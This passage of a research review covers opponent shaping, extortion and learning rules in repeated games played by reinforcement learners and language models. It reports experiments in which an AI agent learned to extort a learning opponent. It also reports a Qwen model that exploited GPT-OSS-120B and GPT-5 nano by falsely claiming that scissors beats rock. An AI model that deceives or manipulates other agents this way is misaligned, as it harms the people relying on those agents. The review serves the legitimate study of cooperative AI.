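| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag 4, both hunt hare 1, lone hare hunter 3, lone stag hunter 0 | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
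| Altered IPD | As in the IPD, but mutual cooperation pays the shaper 6 | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The IPD scores imply that the shaper cooperated in about 3% of rounds and the naive model in more than 99%. This goes beyond extortion, because with these payoffs a fixed policy can average at most 3.67 against a player that replies optimally.

In Chicken, the naive model loses less from being shaped. Two naive models settle into one of the two unequal equilibria, and the 2.00 is an average over runs that favored one or the other. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, which made swerving the naive model's best reply, and the shaper got the better outcome in every run.

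The matching pennies result is harder to interpret. The naive model lost 99% of the time, so it must have become almost perfectly predictable, even though random play would have given it an average payoff of 0. But Garcia Segura and colleagues had cut its learning rate for this game to a tenth of the usual value, because naive models otherwise settled into deterministic play. The lower rate may have made it easier to exploit.

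In the Stag Hunt, both players prefer the same outcome, and the difficulty is coordinating on it. Nine in ten pairs of naive models ended up hunting hare, while every pair with a shaper hunted stag.

The altered IPD shows that the shaper's own payoffs determine what it uses its influence for. When mutual cooperation was its best outcome, it cooperated and got the naive model to cooperate too. When its reward was the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated but the naive model defected. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so it always adds 2 to the sum, and the shaper loses reward in any round where it punishes a defection.

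### Is it only the extra information?

The shaper sees more than the naive model, which might be enough to explain its advantage. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive models the counts of earlier outcomes, but reset the counts after each episode. Both models still scored 1.00 in the iterated prisoner's dilemma and stayed near 0 in matching pennies.

In Chicken, the better-informed model at first seemed to benefit, scoring 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but the pair had started with a bias towards the outcome that favoured it. When the researchers changed the opponent's action labels to different letters, which changed the opponent's starting behaviour, the better-informed model scored 1.00 and the opponent 3.00. The shaper scored 2.99 against a model with those same labels.

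So extra observations within an episode aren't enough. We can't tell from this control how much of the remaining advantage comes from counts that carry over between episodes and how much comes from training on the return of a whole trial.

### Why does the naive model settle for 0.10?

A model that always defected would get at least 1 per round, so the naive model, which gets 0.10, gives up at least 0.9. Relative to the payoffs in each game, this is slightly worse than the result for naive learners playing against Khan and colleagues' Shaper. The naive model's payoff is 90% of the way from the payoff for mutual defection to the payoff for cooperating alone, while those learners' payoff of −2.8 was 80% of the way.

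M-FOS and Shaper played against a new learner in every meta-episode. Garcia Segura and colleagues describe setting up the players at the start of training and mention no later reset. If gemma, the naive model, nevertheless went back to its original weights after every trial, it would make only five updates before starting again. It might then cooperate simply because it had cooperated at the beginning and had no time to learn otherwise.

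Their results also suggest there was none. In one test, they chose action labels that made the naive model reluctant to cooperate. It initially cooperated with probability 0.12 in the first round and 0.21 after mutual cooperation. By the end of training it scored 0.07 against the shaper's 3.98, so it was cooperating in practically every round. Five updates of 100 moves each could hardly have changed it that much.

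The total amount of training is less clear. Each run lasted 200 to 300 epochs, but the researchers don't define an epoch. The naive model made 1,000 to 1,500 updates if an epoch is a trial, or 200 to 300 if it is an episode.

Training penalised both models for drifting from the original gemma, which may have slowed the naive model down but can't have held it at its starting behaviour. The penalty was a coefficient, which started at 0.2, times the KL divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For a model that begins with an even split between two moves, becoming certain of either one brings a penalty of 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14 per move, before accounting for the researchers' rescaling of rewards. That is small compared with the gain of 1 from defecting. With the same settings, pairs of naive models moved all the way to mutual defection, and the reluctant model moved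 a long way in the other direction.

Lack of exploration fits the evidence better, and it may also explain the result for Shaper's naive learners. When the naive model defects only once in 400 moves, four out of five batches contain no defection, so it gets very little evidence that defecting earns more reward. The shaper's behaviour during training fits this too. It cut its own cooperation sharply, held it at a level that kept the naive model cooperating, and then slowly reduced it to almost nothing. A naive model that learns to cooperate while cooperation is still worthwhile may have stopped trying defection by the time cooperation no longer is.

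When the moves were listed in reverse order, both models started out cooperating about 99% of the time. In some runs neither ever changed, although either could have gained by defecting. After Garcia Segura and colleagues added an exploration bonus to the shaper's training, the shaper scored 3.99 and the naive model 0.02. This agrees with the earlier result but is poor evidence of shaping, because the naive model was cooperating from the start and the shaper only had to discover that it could defect. The test with the reluctant model is much better evidence, because there the shaper had to teach cooperation before it could exploit it.

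If exploration is the cause, 0.10 may be temporary. A naive model might return to defection with slightly more randomness or a longer run.

The experiments also favoured the shaper in some ways. Its learning rate and other settings varied by game, and in the IPD by opponent, while the naive model mostly kept standard settings. The main results come from five random seeds. Each shaper faced the same naive model in the final games as in training, so the scores don't show whether a trained shaper could exploit a model it hadn't trained against, and it might need retraining in a new setting.

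### Ordinary training makes language models greedy

Two naive Gemma models ended in mutual defection, as small networks do. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues found the same result in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, using models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, most of them with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These models had learned human-like norms from text and earlier training, and in the IPD they started out more cooperative than pure defectors, but further training removed that cooperation.

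The models played three games, each ten rounds long:

- In the *IPD*, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 5 and a lone cooperator 0. The prompt calls the moves A and B and doesn't name the game, so that a model can't simply recall what it has read about it.
- In *Split No-Comm*, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, and both know all the values. If they ask for more than there is, each gets a share in proportion to its request.
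- In *Trust-and-Split*, they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the coins are worth 10 each to the winning hand and 1 each to the losing one. The players exchange one message each before they make their requests, and then see each other's hands.

The naive method was a version of GRPO, which scores a move by comparing the return that followed it with the returns in similar games. Piche and colleagues ran several complete games from the same random starting conditions and used the average return of the other games as the baseline for each one. Any difference in return then comes from what the players did, not from the starting conditions.

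Every model learned to be greedy in every game. In Split No-Comm, the models asked for as much as possible of everything, including items worth little to them. In Trust-and-Split, they reported their hands truthfully but still asked for all the coins. Two players who do this get five coins each, worth 27.5 on average. They would average 50 each if the player who valued the coins more always took them all.

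Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against much larger models whose weights stayed fixed. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in Trust-and-Split. One of its tactics was to claim that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its reasoning dealt with arithmetic instead of whether the other player might be lying. The same claim worked on OpenAI's closed model GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps.

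Both larger models ran with low reasoning effort. The result for GPT-OSS-120B comes from three seeds, and the result for GPT-5 nano comes from a single run. Neither model was among OpenAI's strongest, so these results don't show that a small model can persuade any large model to give up its coins.

### Training cooperation that resists exploitation

Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with Advantage Alignment, the method by which small networks had learned to reciprocate. During training, each agent played against its current self half the time and against an earlier version of itself the other half.

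In the IPD, pairs of these agents averaged 2.96, just short of the score for full cooperation. The next table gives average scores per round in the other two games, with the first-named player's score first. In Split No-Comm, the greedy player and the unconditional cooperator are fixed programs. In Trust-and-Split, the greedy player is a model trained on its own reward, and the unconditional cooperator is a model trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

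| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, greedy | 82.5, 82.5 | 27.5, 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator, greedy | 68.3, 141.7 | 17.5, 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, itself | 109.8, 109.8 | 41.6, 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment, greedy | 82.0, 86.5 | 26.2, 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment, unconditional cooperator | 134, 102.7 | 44.9, 37.1 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lose little to greedy players, far less than unconditional cooperators do. They also exploit unconditional cooperators, so they reciprocate but are somewhat selfish.

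The agents' average scores against themselves combine successes and failures, because training mostly either worked well or not at all. In each of these games, two of the eight training runs ended at the greedy score. The other six averaged about 119 in Split No-Comm, where the maximum is about 128, and about 46 in Trust-and-Split, where the maximum is 50.

In the most relevant test for shaping, Piche and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a new model against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, as they had earlier against GPT-OSS-120B. This time the learner could not find a way to exploit its opponent. It still maximized only its own reward, but it learned to cooperate because that was now its best reply. A fixed policy that rewards cooperation had therefore shaped another language model's training, much as the Good Shepherd's fixed policies shaped small networks.

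Piche and colleagues tested whether a prompt could replace training by telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explaining what that meant in each game. The model played tit-for-tat in the IPD but didn't cooperate reliably in the two negotiation games.

The shaping term was necessary, since every run without it ended in greed, but it wasn't sufficient. Over three seeds, removing the earlier versions from training lowered the average in Split No-Comm from 111 to 83. In Trust-and-Split, removing the shared starting conditions lowered the average from 41 to 27. If the shaping term was too large, an agent could increase its credit by doing badly itself, because the product of two negative advantages is positive.

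The method has not transferred easily to other models. With the settings that worked for Qwen, all three runs of Olmo3 7B Instruct, an open model, broke down after about 400 steps and began to produce malformed text. The researchers hadn't tuned the settings for Olmo, so this may be fixable. During training, but not afterward, each agent must also know the other's rewards, which is easy in self-play but unlikely between competing companies.

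### A shortened LOLA term

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, went back to LOLA itself. LOLA's cross-derivative is far too large to compute for a language model, so their method, Foresight Policy Optimization (FoPO), replaces it with products of first derivatives. Let r₁ be the ratio between the new and old probabilities of agent 1's current message, and r₂ the same ratio for agent 2's reply. O₁ and O₂ are the quantities that PPO would raise for each agent, which are r₁ and r₂ multiplied by the agents' advantages. FoPO adds

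η · (O₁ ∇r₂)ᵀ (∇r₁ ∇O₂)

to the usual PPO update. The first bracket stands for how much agent 2's reply matters to agent 1, and the second for agent 1's influence on what agent 2 learns. When PPO isn't limiting the size of the update, O₁ contains agent 1's advantage and ∇O₂ contains agent 2's. The added term is therefore proportional to the product of the two, which makes FoPO a close relative of Advantage Alignment.

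Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on two language games. In one, a speaker names features of an object and a listener tries to identify the object in as few turns as possible. In the other, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word first. The researchers report better results than with standard training methods, in these games and in a separate set of strategic tasks.

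This is evidence that a LOLA-style term can help a language model reason about another player, but much weaker evidence about shaping another model's training. In the guessing game both players receive the same reward, and in the word game one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither is a social dilemma. Both roles also share the same weights, so FoPO is anticipating the model's own learning.

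### Changing weights and changing the conversation

ShapeLLM and the attack on GPT-OSS-120B both end with one model taking most of the reward, but only ShapeLLM changed the other model's weights. That model was learning from their games, so its changed behaviour persists when a new game begins and might carry over to other opponents, though Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test that. A false claim in the prompt misled GPT-OSS-120B without changing its weights, so the attack would not affect how it starts its next conversation.

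A frozen model can still adapt to what it reads, and Weis and colleagues showed in small networks that a learner can extort agents that adapt this way. The Trust-and-Split result doesn't establish the same for large language models, because it could be plain deception, which works even on a model that doesn't adapt. A test would have to check whether the frozen model's play changes over the ten rounds in response to earlier rewards and punishments.

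For now, an agent can shape another model's weights only if that model keeps training on the games they play together. Garcia Segura and colleagues identify continually learning models as the case to worry about, but the games they tested differ greatly from that case, with two moves, fixed tokens and no conversation. Piche and colleagues allowed free messages, but only between two players and limited to one message per player in each round.

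## Is shaping a form of commitment, and can it be exploited?

An agent in a repeated game can make choices at three levels. A naive learner improves its actions and takes the other agent's policy as given. A shaper chooses a policy, knowing that the other agent will adapt to it. The agent's designer usually makes the third choice, which is between learning rules such as naive learning and LOLA.

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader commits to a policy before the other player responds. A shaper gets much of this leader's advantage, although it can't make a binding commitment.

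### Leading by committing first

The other player, the follower, gives its best reply to whatever the leader has committed to. In this invented game, the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader plays B** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players choose at the same time, the leader plays A, because A gives it 1 more than B whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is X, so the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader can commit to B first, the follower replies with Y, so the leader gets 3 and the follower gets 2.

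The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If it plays A with probability q, the follower expects q from X and 2(1 − q) from Y, so it prefers Y while q is below 2/3. The leader's expected payoff is then 3 + q. As q rises toward 2/3, this approaches 3.67 and the follower's payoff falls toward 0.67, which is less than it gets when nobody commits. A leader's Stackelberg value is the most it can get by committing, which here is 3.67.

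In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, committing to a move gains nothing, because defecting is the follower's best reply to either move. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the leader can commit to a policy that responds to the follower's moves. With payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, a fixed extorter can get close to −0.5 per round, the leader's Stackelberg value.

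### Does a shaper commit itself?

A shaper can take the leader's position by changing its policy more slowly than the other agent. Balaguer and colleagues' shapers, for example, kept one policy for 50 of the learner's gradient steps. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) describes a similar condition in the theory of extortion, where extorters succeed only if they stick to their strategy or change it more slowly than their co-players do.

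An agent can also lead by anticipating more of the other agent's learning updates, as LOLA does for the next update and M-FOS does for a whole series.

The reasoning is causal in both cases because the shaper's policy changes the rewards the other agent learns from. It doesn't require the two agents' choices to be correlated, unlike the reasoning of embedded agents that cooperate because they expect a copy to do the same.

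The learned policy can still reasonably be called a commitment. Extortion relies on refusing to cooperate even though this lowers the extorter's own reward. An agent that reconsidered after every round would stop refusing, but the extorter continues because its parameters stay fixed until the meta-episode ends. When Meulemans and colleagues trained extorters against each other, they learned to concede because neither changed more slowly than the other, so neither had a follower.

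A policy that stays fixed for long enough has the effect of a promise. But the researchers set the update schedules in all these experiments. The shapers learned to use the leader's position, but none learned to gain it by holding its own policy fixed.

Commitment also doesn't explain everything shapers achieve. In the IPD, Khan and colleagues' Shaper and the language model trained with ShapeLLM scored above their Stackelberg values.

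### Playing against a learning algorithm

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) analyses how much a player, called the optimiser, can get in a long game against a learner. A learner's *regret* is how much more total reward it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same moves by the optimiser. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer.

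Against any no-regret learner, the optimiser can secure almost its Stackelberg value per round, as long as each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than its alternatives. In the invented game above, the optimiser could play A with probability 0.65 in every round. Each X would then lower the learner's payoff by 0.05 on average, so a no-regret learner would play X less and less often, and the optimiser's average payoff would approach 3.65. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out that playing a fixed strategy every round is enough. The optimiser doesn't have to announce the strategy, because the learner finds the best reply from its own payoffs.

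The guarantee is weaker with several learners. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game in which two no-regret learners keep the optimiser below its Stackelberg value. The optimiser can still secure a version of that value defined as if the learners coordinated their replies through a shared signal.

Some no-regret learners let the optimiser get much more. Many common algorithms are *mean-based*, which means that they almost always play the action with the highest total reward so far. Deng and colleagues constructed this game, with the optimiser's payoff first and 0.01 standing for any small positive number:

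| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser's Stackelberg value is 0. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, which gives the optimiser a payoff of −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0 in every column.

But suppose the optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, the learner plays Left. Left's total rises to 5, and Mid's falls to −500. Left loses its lead about five rounds into the second half. The learner then switches to Right, whose total is 0, and stays there because Mid's total takes all 500 rounds to climb back to 0. The optimiser gets 2 in almost every round of the second half, so it averages about 1 over the whole game.

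The optimiser gains here by abandoning the behaviour the learner has adapted to, which is the opposite of keeping a commitment. M-FOS did much the same when it alternated between extortion and defection. Deng and colleagues showed that the optimiser's best plan depends only on the learner's running totals, but left open how to calculate it. M-FOS in effect searches for such a plan by trial and error.

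The learner in this example has almost no regret, because no single column would have earned it more than 0 against those moves. But it does have *swap regret*, which allows a separate replacement for each action. It would have earned about 495 more if it had played Mid every time it played Right.

Deng and colleagues proved that the optimiser can't average more than its Stackelberg value in a long game in any of these cases:

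- The learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero.
- The learner is no-regret and has only two actions.
- The learner is no-regret and the game is constant-sum, like matching pennies.

Low swap regret protects the learner because, across the rounds where it plays a given action, that action must be close to the best reply to the optimiser's average play in those rounds. Otherwise, the learner would have done better by swapping it for another action. The optimiser therefore gets no more from those rounds than it would by committing to that average play. If the learner has only two actions, low regret already implies low swap regret.

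The naive learners that M-FOS beat in matching pennies had regret of at least 0.20 per round. They averaged −0.20, while the better of always playing heads and always playing tails averages at least 0 against any sequence of moves. A no-regret algorithm would have held M-FOS to an average of about 0 in a long enough game.

Regret is a poor guide in the IPD because it takes the other player's moves as given. Defecting earns more against any given sequence of moves, so a learner with no regret over its moves ends up defecting even against tit-for-tat. A shaper can neither exploit such a learner nor cooperate with it. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, make a general version of this objection. They describe an opponent that either copies the learner's first move forever or does the opposite forever. The learner must make that move before it can find out which,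 so no algorithm can guarantee the best reply.

A learner could measure regret over whole policies instead of single moves, treating each inner episode as one round. Low swap regret would then limit a shaper to its Stackelberg value, but in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) that value is what an extorter gets. Extortion works best against a learner that always finds its best reply. To resist it, a player has to refuse the extorter's terms even when accepting them would give it a higher payoff.

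### Refusing to give way

Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the usual arrangement by fixing the other player's policy and letting the extorter choose how much to demand. They call a policy *unbending* if raising the extortion factor always lowers the extorter's payoff. The extorter's best choice against such a policy is an equal split.

One example is a player Y that always returns cooperation and forgives one defection in five. With payoffs of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, Y's average falls short of −1 by twice as much as the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player, X, extorts with a factor of χ, it imposes a second relation between the two averages. Only one pair of payoffs satisfies both, and X's is

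s_X = −2 + χ/(2χ − 1).

| X's extortion factor | X's average | Y's average |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1.33 | −1.67 |
| 3 | −1.40 | −1.80 |
| Very large | −1.50 | −2 |

With a factor of 3, X would average −0.71 and Y −1.57 if Y always cooperated. If Y refuses, Y loses 0.23 per round and X loses 0.69. Refusing benefits Y only if X responds by demanding less.

Chen and Fu also studied gradient learners facing a fixed unbending player, in a game where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 0. Against policies like Y's, the learner learned to return all cooperation from every starting point. Against a second kind of unbending policy, some learners ended up always defecting, depending on their starting point.

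An unbending player is also a leader, so who gives way depends on which player changes more slowly. Chen and Fu let both players learn and varied their relative speeds. They report that unbending players can secure fair outcomes even when they learn quickly, as long as they remain partly unbending. For one kind of policy, their equations keep two of the unbending player's four probabilities fixed, so that player stays partly committed at any learning speed.

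### How people respond to extortion

Hilbe and colleagues tested whether people make good followers. Each of 60 students played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. The students didn't know that their opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Each round paid €0.30 for mutual cooperation, €0.10 for mutual defection, €0.50 for defecting alone and nothing for cooperating alone.

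Two of the programs played extortion strategies, with extortion factors of 3 and 1.5. The other two always cooperated after the student cooperated, and sometimes cooperated after the student defected. Against any of the four, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

| Program | Students | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | €0.208 |
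| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extorters earned more than the students they played against but less than the generous programs did. Students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds with extorters and 67.7% with generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extorters never cooperated, compared with one of the 30 facing generous programs.

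The programs' probabilities imply that the strong extorter would have earned about €0.37 per round from a student who always cooperated, so the students' refusals to cooperate cost it almost half of that. The students also lost money, since their total earnings work out at about €0.13 per round and full cooperation would have brought them about €0.19. Hilbe and colleagues estimate that a student who cooperated in 10% fewer rounds lost €0.011 per round and cost the strong extorter €0.029.

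Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as costly punishment of unfair treatment, and more than half of the students reported that equality had affected their decisions. Simple reciprocity could also explain much of it. Students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise. Someone who mostly copies the other player will cooperate less with a program that cooperates less, even without noticing the extortion. Sixty rounds may also have been too few for students to learn the best reply, although Hilbe and colleagues point out that the generous programs were just as complex. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses an experiment of this kind, also questions whether selfish learning fully explains how people adapt.

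Extorters do better with people under other conditions. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, extorters who cooperated often enough got more cooperation when partners could see the extorter's chosen probability of cooperating, rather than only the resulting move. A visible policy works more like a commitment, because the other player doesn't have to infer it. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (*Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, 2016) also found that extortion readily emerged when players differed in strategic power.

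Outside rewards can make human extorters more stubborn. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players competing for a €10 bonus kept extorting even though their partners often defected in response. Without the bonus, they would have earned less than generous players.

### When two agents want different deals

Resistance hurts both sides if each holds out for a deal it considers fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied agents that train separately and then meet, as the agents of two companies might. In one of their games, each player chooses Bach or Stravinsky in every round. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, neither gets anything.

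Bach gives the higher total payoff, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Both outcomes are equilibria, and each is fair by a reasonable principle. Stastny and colleagues call a conflict between such principles normative disagreement.

When LOLA agents trained in separate pairs were matched with each other without further training, the new pairs all cooperated in the IPD. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, the original pairs had settled on different outcomes, and agents with incompatible habits failed to coordinate. Both acted as leaders, much like the LOLA agents that crashed in Chicken.

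The researchers also tested approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an algorithm in which each agent follows a policy that maximises a chosen measure of welfare. The agent punishes the other for departing from that policy. They used a version of the Coin Game in which the most productive way to play favours one agent. Scores ranged from 0 for complete failure to 1 for the best result by some measure of welfare. Two agents that maximised total reward scored 0.82, and two that also valued equality scored 0.95.

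When the first agent maximised total reward and the second also valued equality, the score fell to 0.12. Agents in this game sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fairer split for defection and punished it. When the principles were reversed, the score was 0.92, probably because neither agent claimed more than the other would allow.

Stastny and colleagues' solution was to let an agent accept several principles. If it detects that its partner is following a different one, it picks again from its own set, and it punishes only real defection. The score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent accepted both principles, and to 0.91 when the first did. But a flexible agent ends up following whichever principle an inflexible partner uses. Designers therefore have a reason to build inflexible agents, and two inflexible agents with different principles will fail to cooperate.

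### Can learning rules be in equilibrium?

Brafman and Tennenholtz treat the choice of learning algorithm as a move in a game between designers. An *efficient learning equilibrium* is a pair of algorithms that meets two conditions in every game of some class, even though the players don't know at first which game they are in:

- If both players use the algorithms, each soon earns about as much as in a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.
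- If either player switches to any other algorithm, it soon gains practically nothing by doing so.

"Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the required precision.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such a pair exists if players can see each other's actions and payoffs. With k actions each, the players first spend k² rounds trying every combination, then calculate the same Nash equilibrium and keep playing it. If one player deviates, the other switches to minimising the deviator's payoff. The punishing player may not know all the payoffs yet, so it assumes that every untried combination gives the deviator nothing, and corrects this as it learns more.

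In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-round equilibrium is mutual defection, so stable learning rules don't by themselves produce cooperation. Brafman and Tennenholtz therefore add a version that aims for the highest total payoff. It allows payments between the players when one would otherwise do worse than it could on its own. The threat of punishment then supports mutual cooperation.

Players still need a shared way to choose among equilibria, which Stastny and colleagues' mismatched agents lacked. They also need to see each other's payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz give two games that look identical to player 1 because its payoffs are the same in both. In one, equilibrium play gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and player 2 a payoff of 9. By acting as if the game were the other one, player 2 can raise its payoff to 10, which reduces player 1's to 1.

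Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, prove a related result for learners that see only their own actions and payoffs. If such a learning rule leads to the highest total payoff in a broad class of games when everyone uses it, then in some game a player can gain by switching to another rule of the same kind.

The proof uses a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.5 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection, 0.8 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. Player 1 keeps the original rule but gives it false payoffs, replacing 0.8 with 0.9, 0.5 with 0.02 and 0.2 with 0.01. Mutual cooperation now appears to give a total of 0.52, while player 1 defecting alone appears to give 0.9. The rule therefore leads to player 1 defecting alone, where player 1 actually gets 0.8 and player 2 gets nothing.

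Two LOLA agents in the IPD don't form a learning equilibrium either, because M-FOS can score higher against a LOLA agent than a second LOLA agent does. M-FOS needs a lot of training to do this, but Brafman and Tennenholtz's definition requires that no player can gain by switching to another algorithm, however much training that algorithm has had.

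## Which learning rules would selection favour?

If designers copy the learning rules that earn the most reward, a rule's reward determines how many agents use it. A learning equilibrium only requires that no single player gains by switching rules. Selection also depends on how well a rule performs once it has spread, because its users then mostly meet each other.

Evolutionary game theory treats each learning rule as a strategy in a larger game, where the payoff is the score an agent gets by learning with that rule against a given partner.

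### Invasion and replicator dynamics

A rule can *invade* a population if a few newcomers who use it earn more than the residents. Because newcomers are rare at first, nearly all their partners are residents, so the test is whether a newcomer earns more against a resident than residents earn against each other.

*Replicator dynamics* describe how the shares change after that. Rules that score above the population's average gain users, and the others lose them. If a share x of a very large population uses rule A and everyone else uses rule B, x grows at the rate

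x(1 − x) · (f_A − f_B).

Here f_A and f_B are the average scores of the two rules. These scores depend on x because x determines how often agents meet each kind of partner. One rule may take over from any starting mix, or the two may settle at a stable ratio. In other cases, the starting mix determines which rule wins.

### LOLA, M-FOS and naive learning

The next table applies the invasion test to scores published by Foerster and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues. Neither team simulated an evolving population, so the results are only calculations from their scores. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. In Chicken, each player gets 0 if both swerve and −100 if both go straight.

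| Game | Residents | Newcomer | Newcomer's score | Residents' score | Can it invade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | Naive | LOLA | −1.28 | −1.99 | Yes |
| IPD | LOLA | Naive | −1.54 | −1.04 | No |
| IPD | LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.17 | −1.04 | No |
| IPD | LOLA | M-FOS | −0.73 | −1.09 | Yes |
| IPD | M-FOS | LOLA | −2.09 | −1.01 | No |
| Chicken | Naive | LOLA | 0.94 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Chicken | M-FOS | LOLA | 0.87 | −0.01 | Yes |
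| Chicken | LOLA | M-FOS | −0.94 | −85.96 | Yes |
| Chicken | M-FOS, chosen start | LOLA | −1.5 | −0.01 | No |

In the IPD, LOLA strictly dominates naive learning, scoring higher against either kind of partner. Its lead is 0.71 when everyone else is naive and 0.50 when everyone else uses LOLA, so it takes over whatever the starting mix. Naive learners' scores rise from −1.99 towards −1.54 as LOLA spreads, but they still die out because LOLA agents score higher.

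LOLA does much worse in Chicken. If a share x of the population uses LOLA and the rest use M-FOS, the two rules earn the same when

0.87(1 − x) − 85.96x = −0.01(1 − x) − 0.94x,

which gives x = 0.88/85.90, or about 1%. A rare LOLA agent profits because its M-FOS partners swerve. Above 1%, LOLA agents crash into each other often enough to wipe out that profit. Against naive learners the same calculation gives 1.1%, so LOLA can't displace even naive learning in this game.

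M-FOS does better if it also chooses its starting policy. LOLA then swerves and gets −1.5, so it can't invade a population of these M-FOS agents, assuming that pairs of them still score about −0.01. Lu and colleagues report no separate score for such pairs.

The M-FOS results need more caution than the comparison between LOLA and naive learning. A LOLA agent applies the same formula to every partner, but Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS separately for each opponent. Its scores therefore come from several networks, trained with two different optimisers, rather than from one fixed strategy. When PPO is used throughout, M-FOS's lead over LOLA in the IPD shrinks to 0.06 when LOLA is common and 0.01 when M-FOS is common.

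An agent in a mixed population would have to recognise its partner and use the right network, or retrain for each partner. Shapers that met unfamiliar shapers without further training often did badly. The scores also leave out the computation needed for training, which is much higher for M-FOS.

### Extorters do badly once they meet each other

The same arithmetic shows why exploiting naive learners isn't enough. In the IPD above, a fixed extorter with a factor of 3 averages −0.71 against a naive learner that has learned to cooperate, while the naive learner averages −1.57. Two extorters average −2 each, and two naive learners also end up at −2.

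In each such meeting, the extorter's gain above −2 is three times the naive learner's. The two kinds therefore earn the same when extorters outnumber naive learners three to one, and at that ratio everyone averages −1.68. Extorters can't take over, because a naive learner among extorters earns more than the extorters earn from each other. This idealised case ignores the time naive learners need to adapt.

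Adami and Hintze (2012) showed in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* that a strategy can win every match and still disappear from a population. They used payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. One zero-determinant strategy held every partner to an average of 2, however the partner played. Against Pavlov, it averaged 2.455 to Pavlov's 2.

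But two Pavlov players get 3 each, while two players using the zero-determinant strategy get 2 each. If Pavlov's share of the population is y, its average payoff is higher than the zero-determinant strategy's by (3 − 2.455)y, which is positive whenever y is above zero. Pavlov took over in both Adami and Hintze's replicator calculations and their simulations with 1,024 agents.

Mutation also works against the zero-determinant strategy, because a mutant usually lacks the exact probabilities the strategy depends on. When Adami and Hintze started populations with the strategy and let its probabilities mutate, the populations evolved into a generous cooperator, even though the original strategy can beat that cooperator when nothing mutates.

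Extorters can still help a population reach cooperation. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated populations in which agents copied successful strategies and occasionally tried a random one. When only always-defect and Pavlov were available, defectors could dominate for a long time. Extorters earn the same as defectors in a population of defectors, so they could spread by chance, and the cooperative Pavlov strategy then replaced them.

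Later work accepts the general result. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games*, for example, describes extortionate strategies as individually powerful but evolutionarily unstable.

### Why generosity spreads

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that the zero-determinant strategies that do well in populations are generous. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation.

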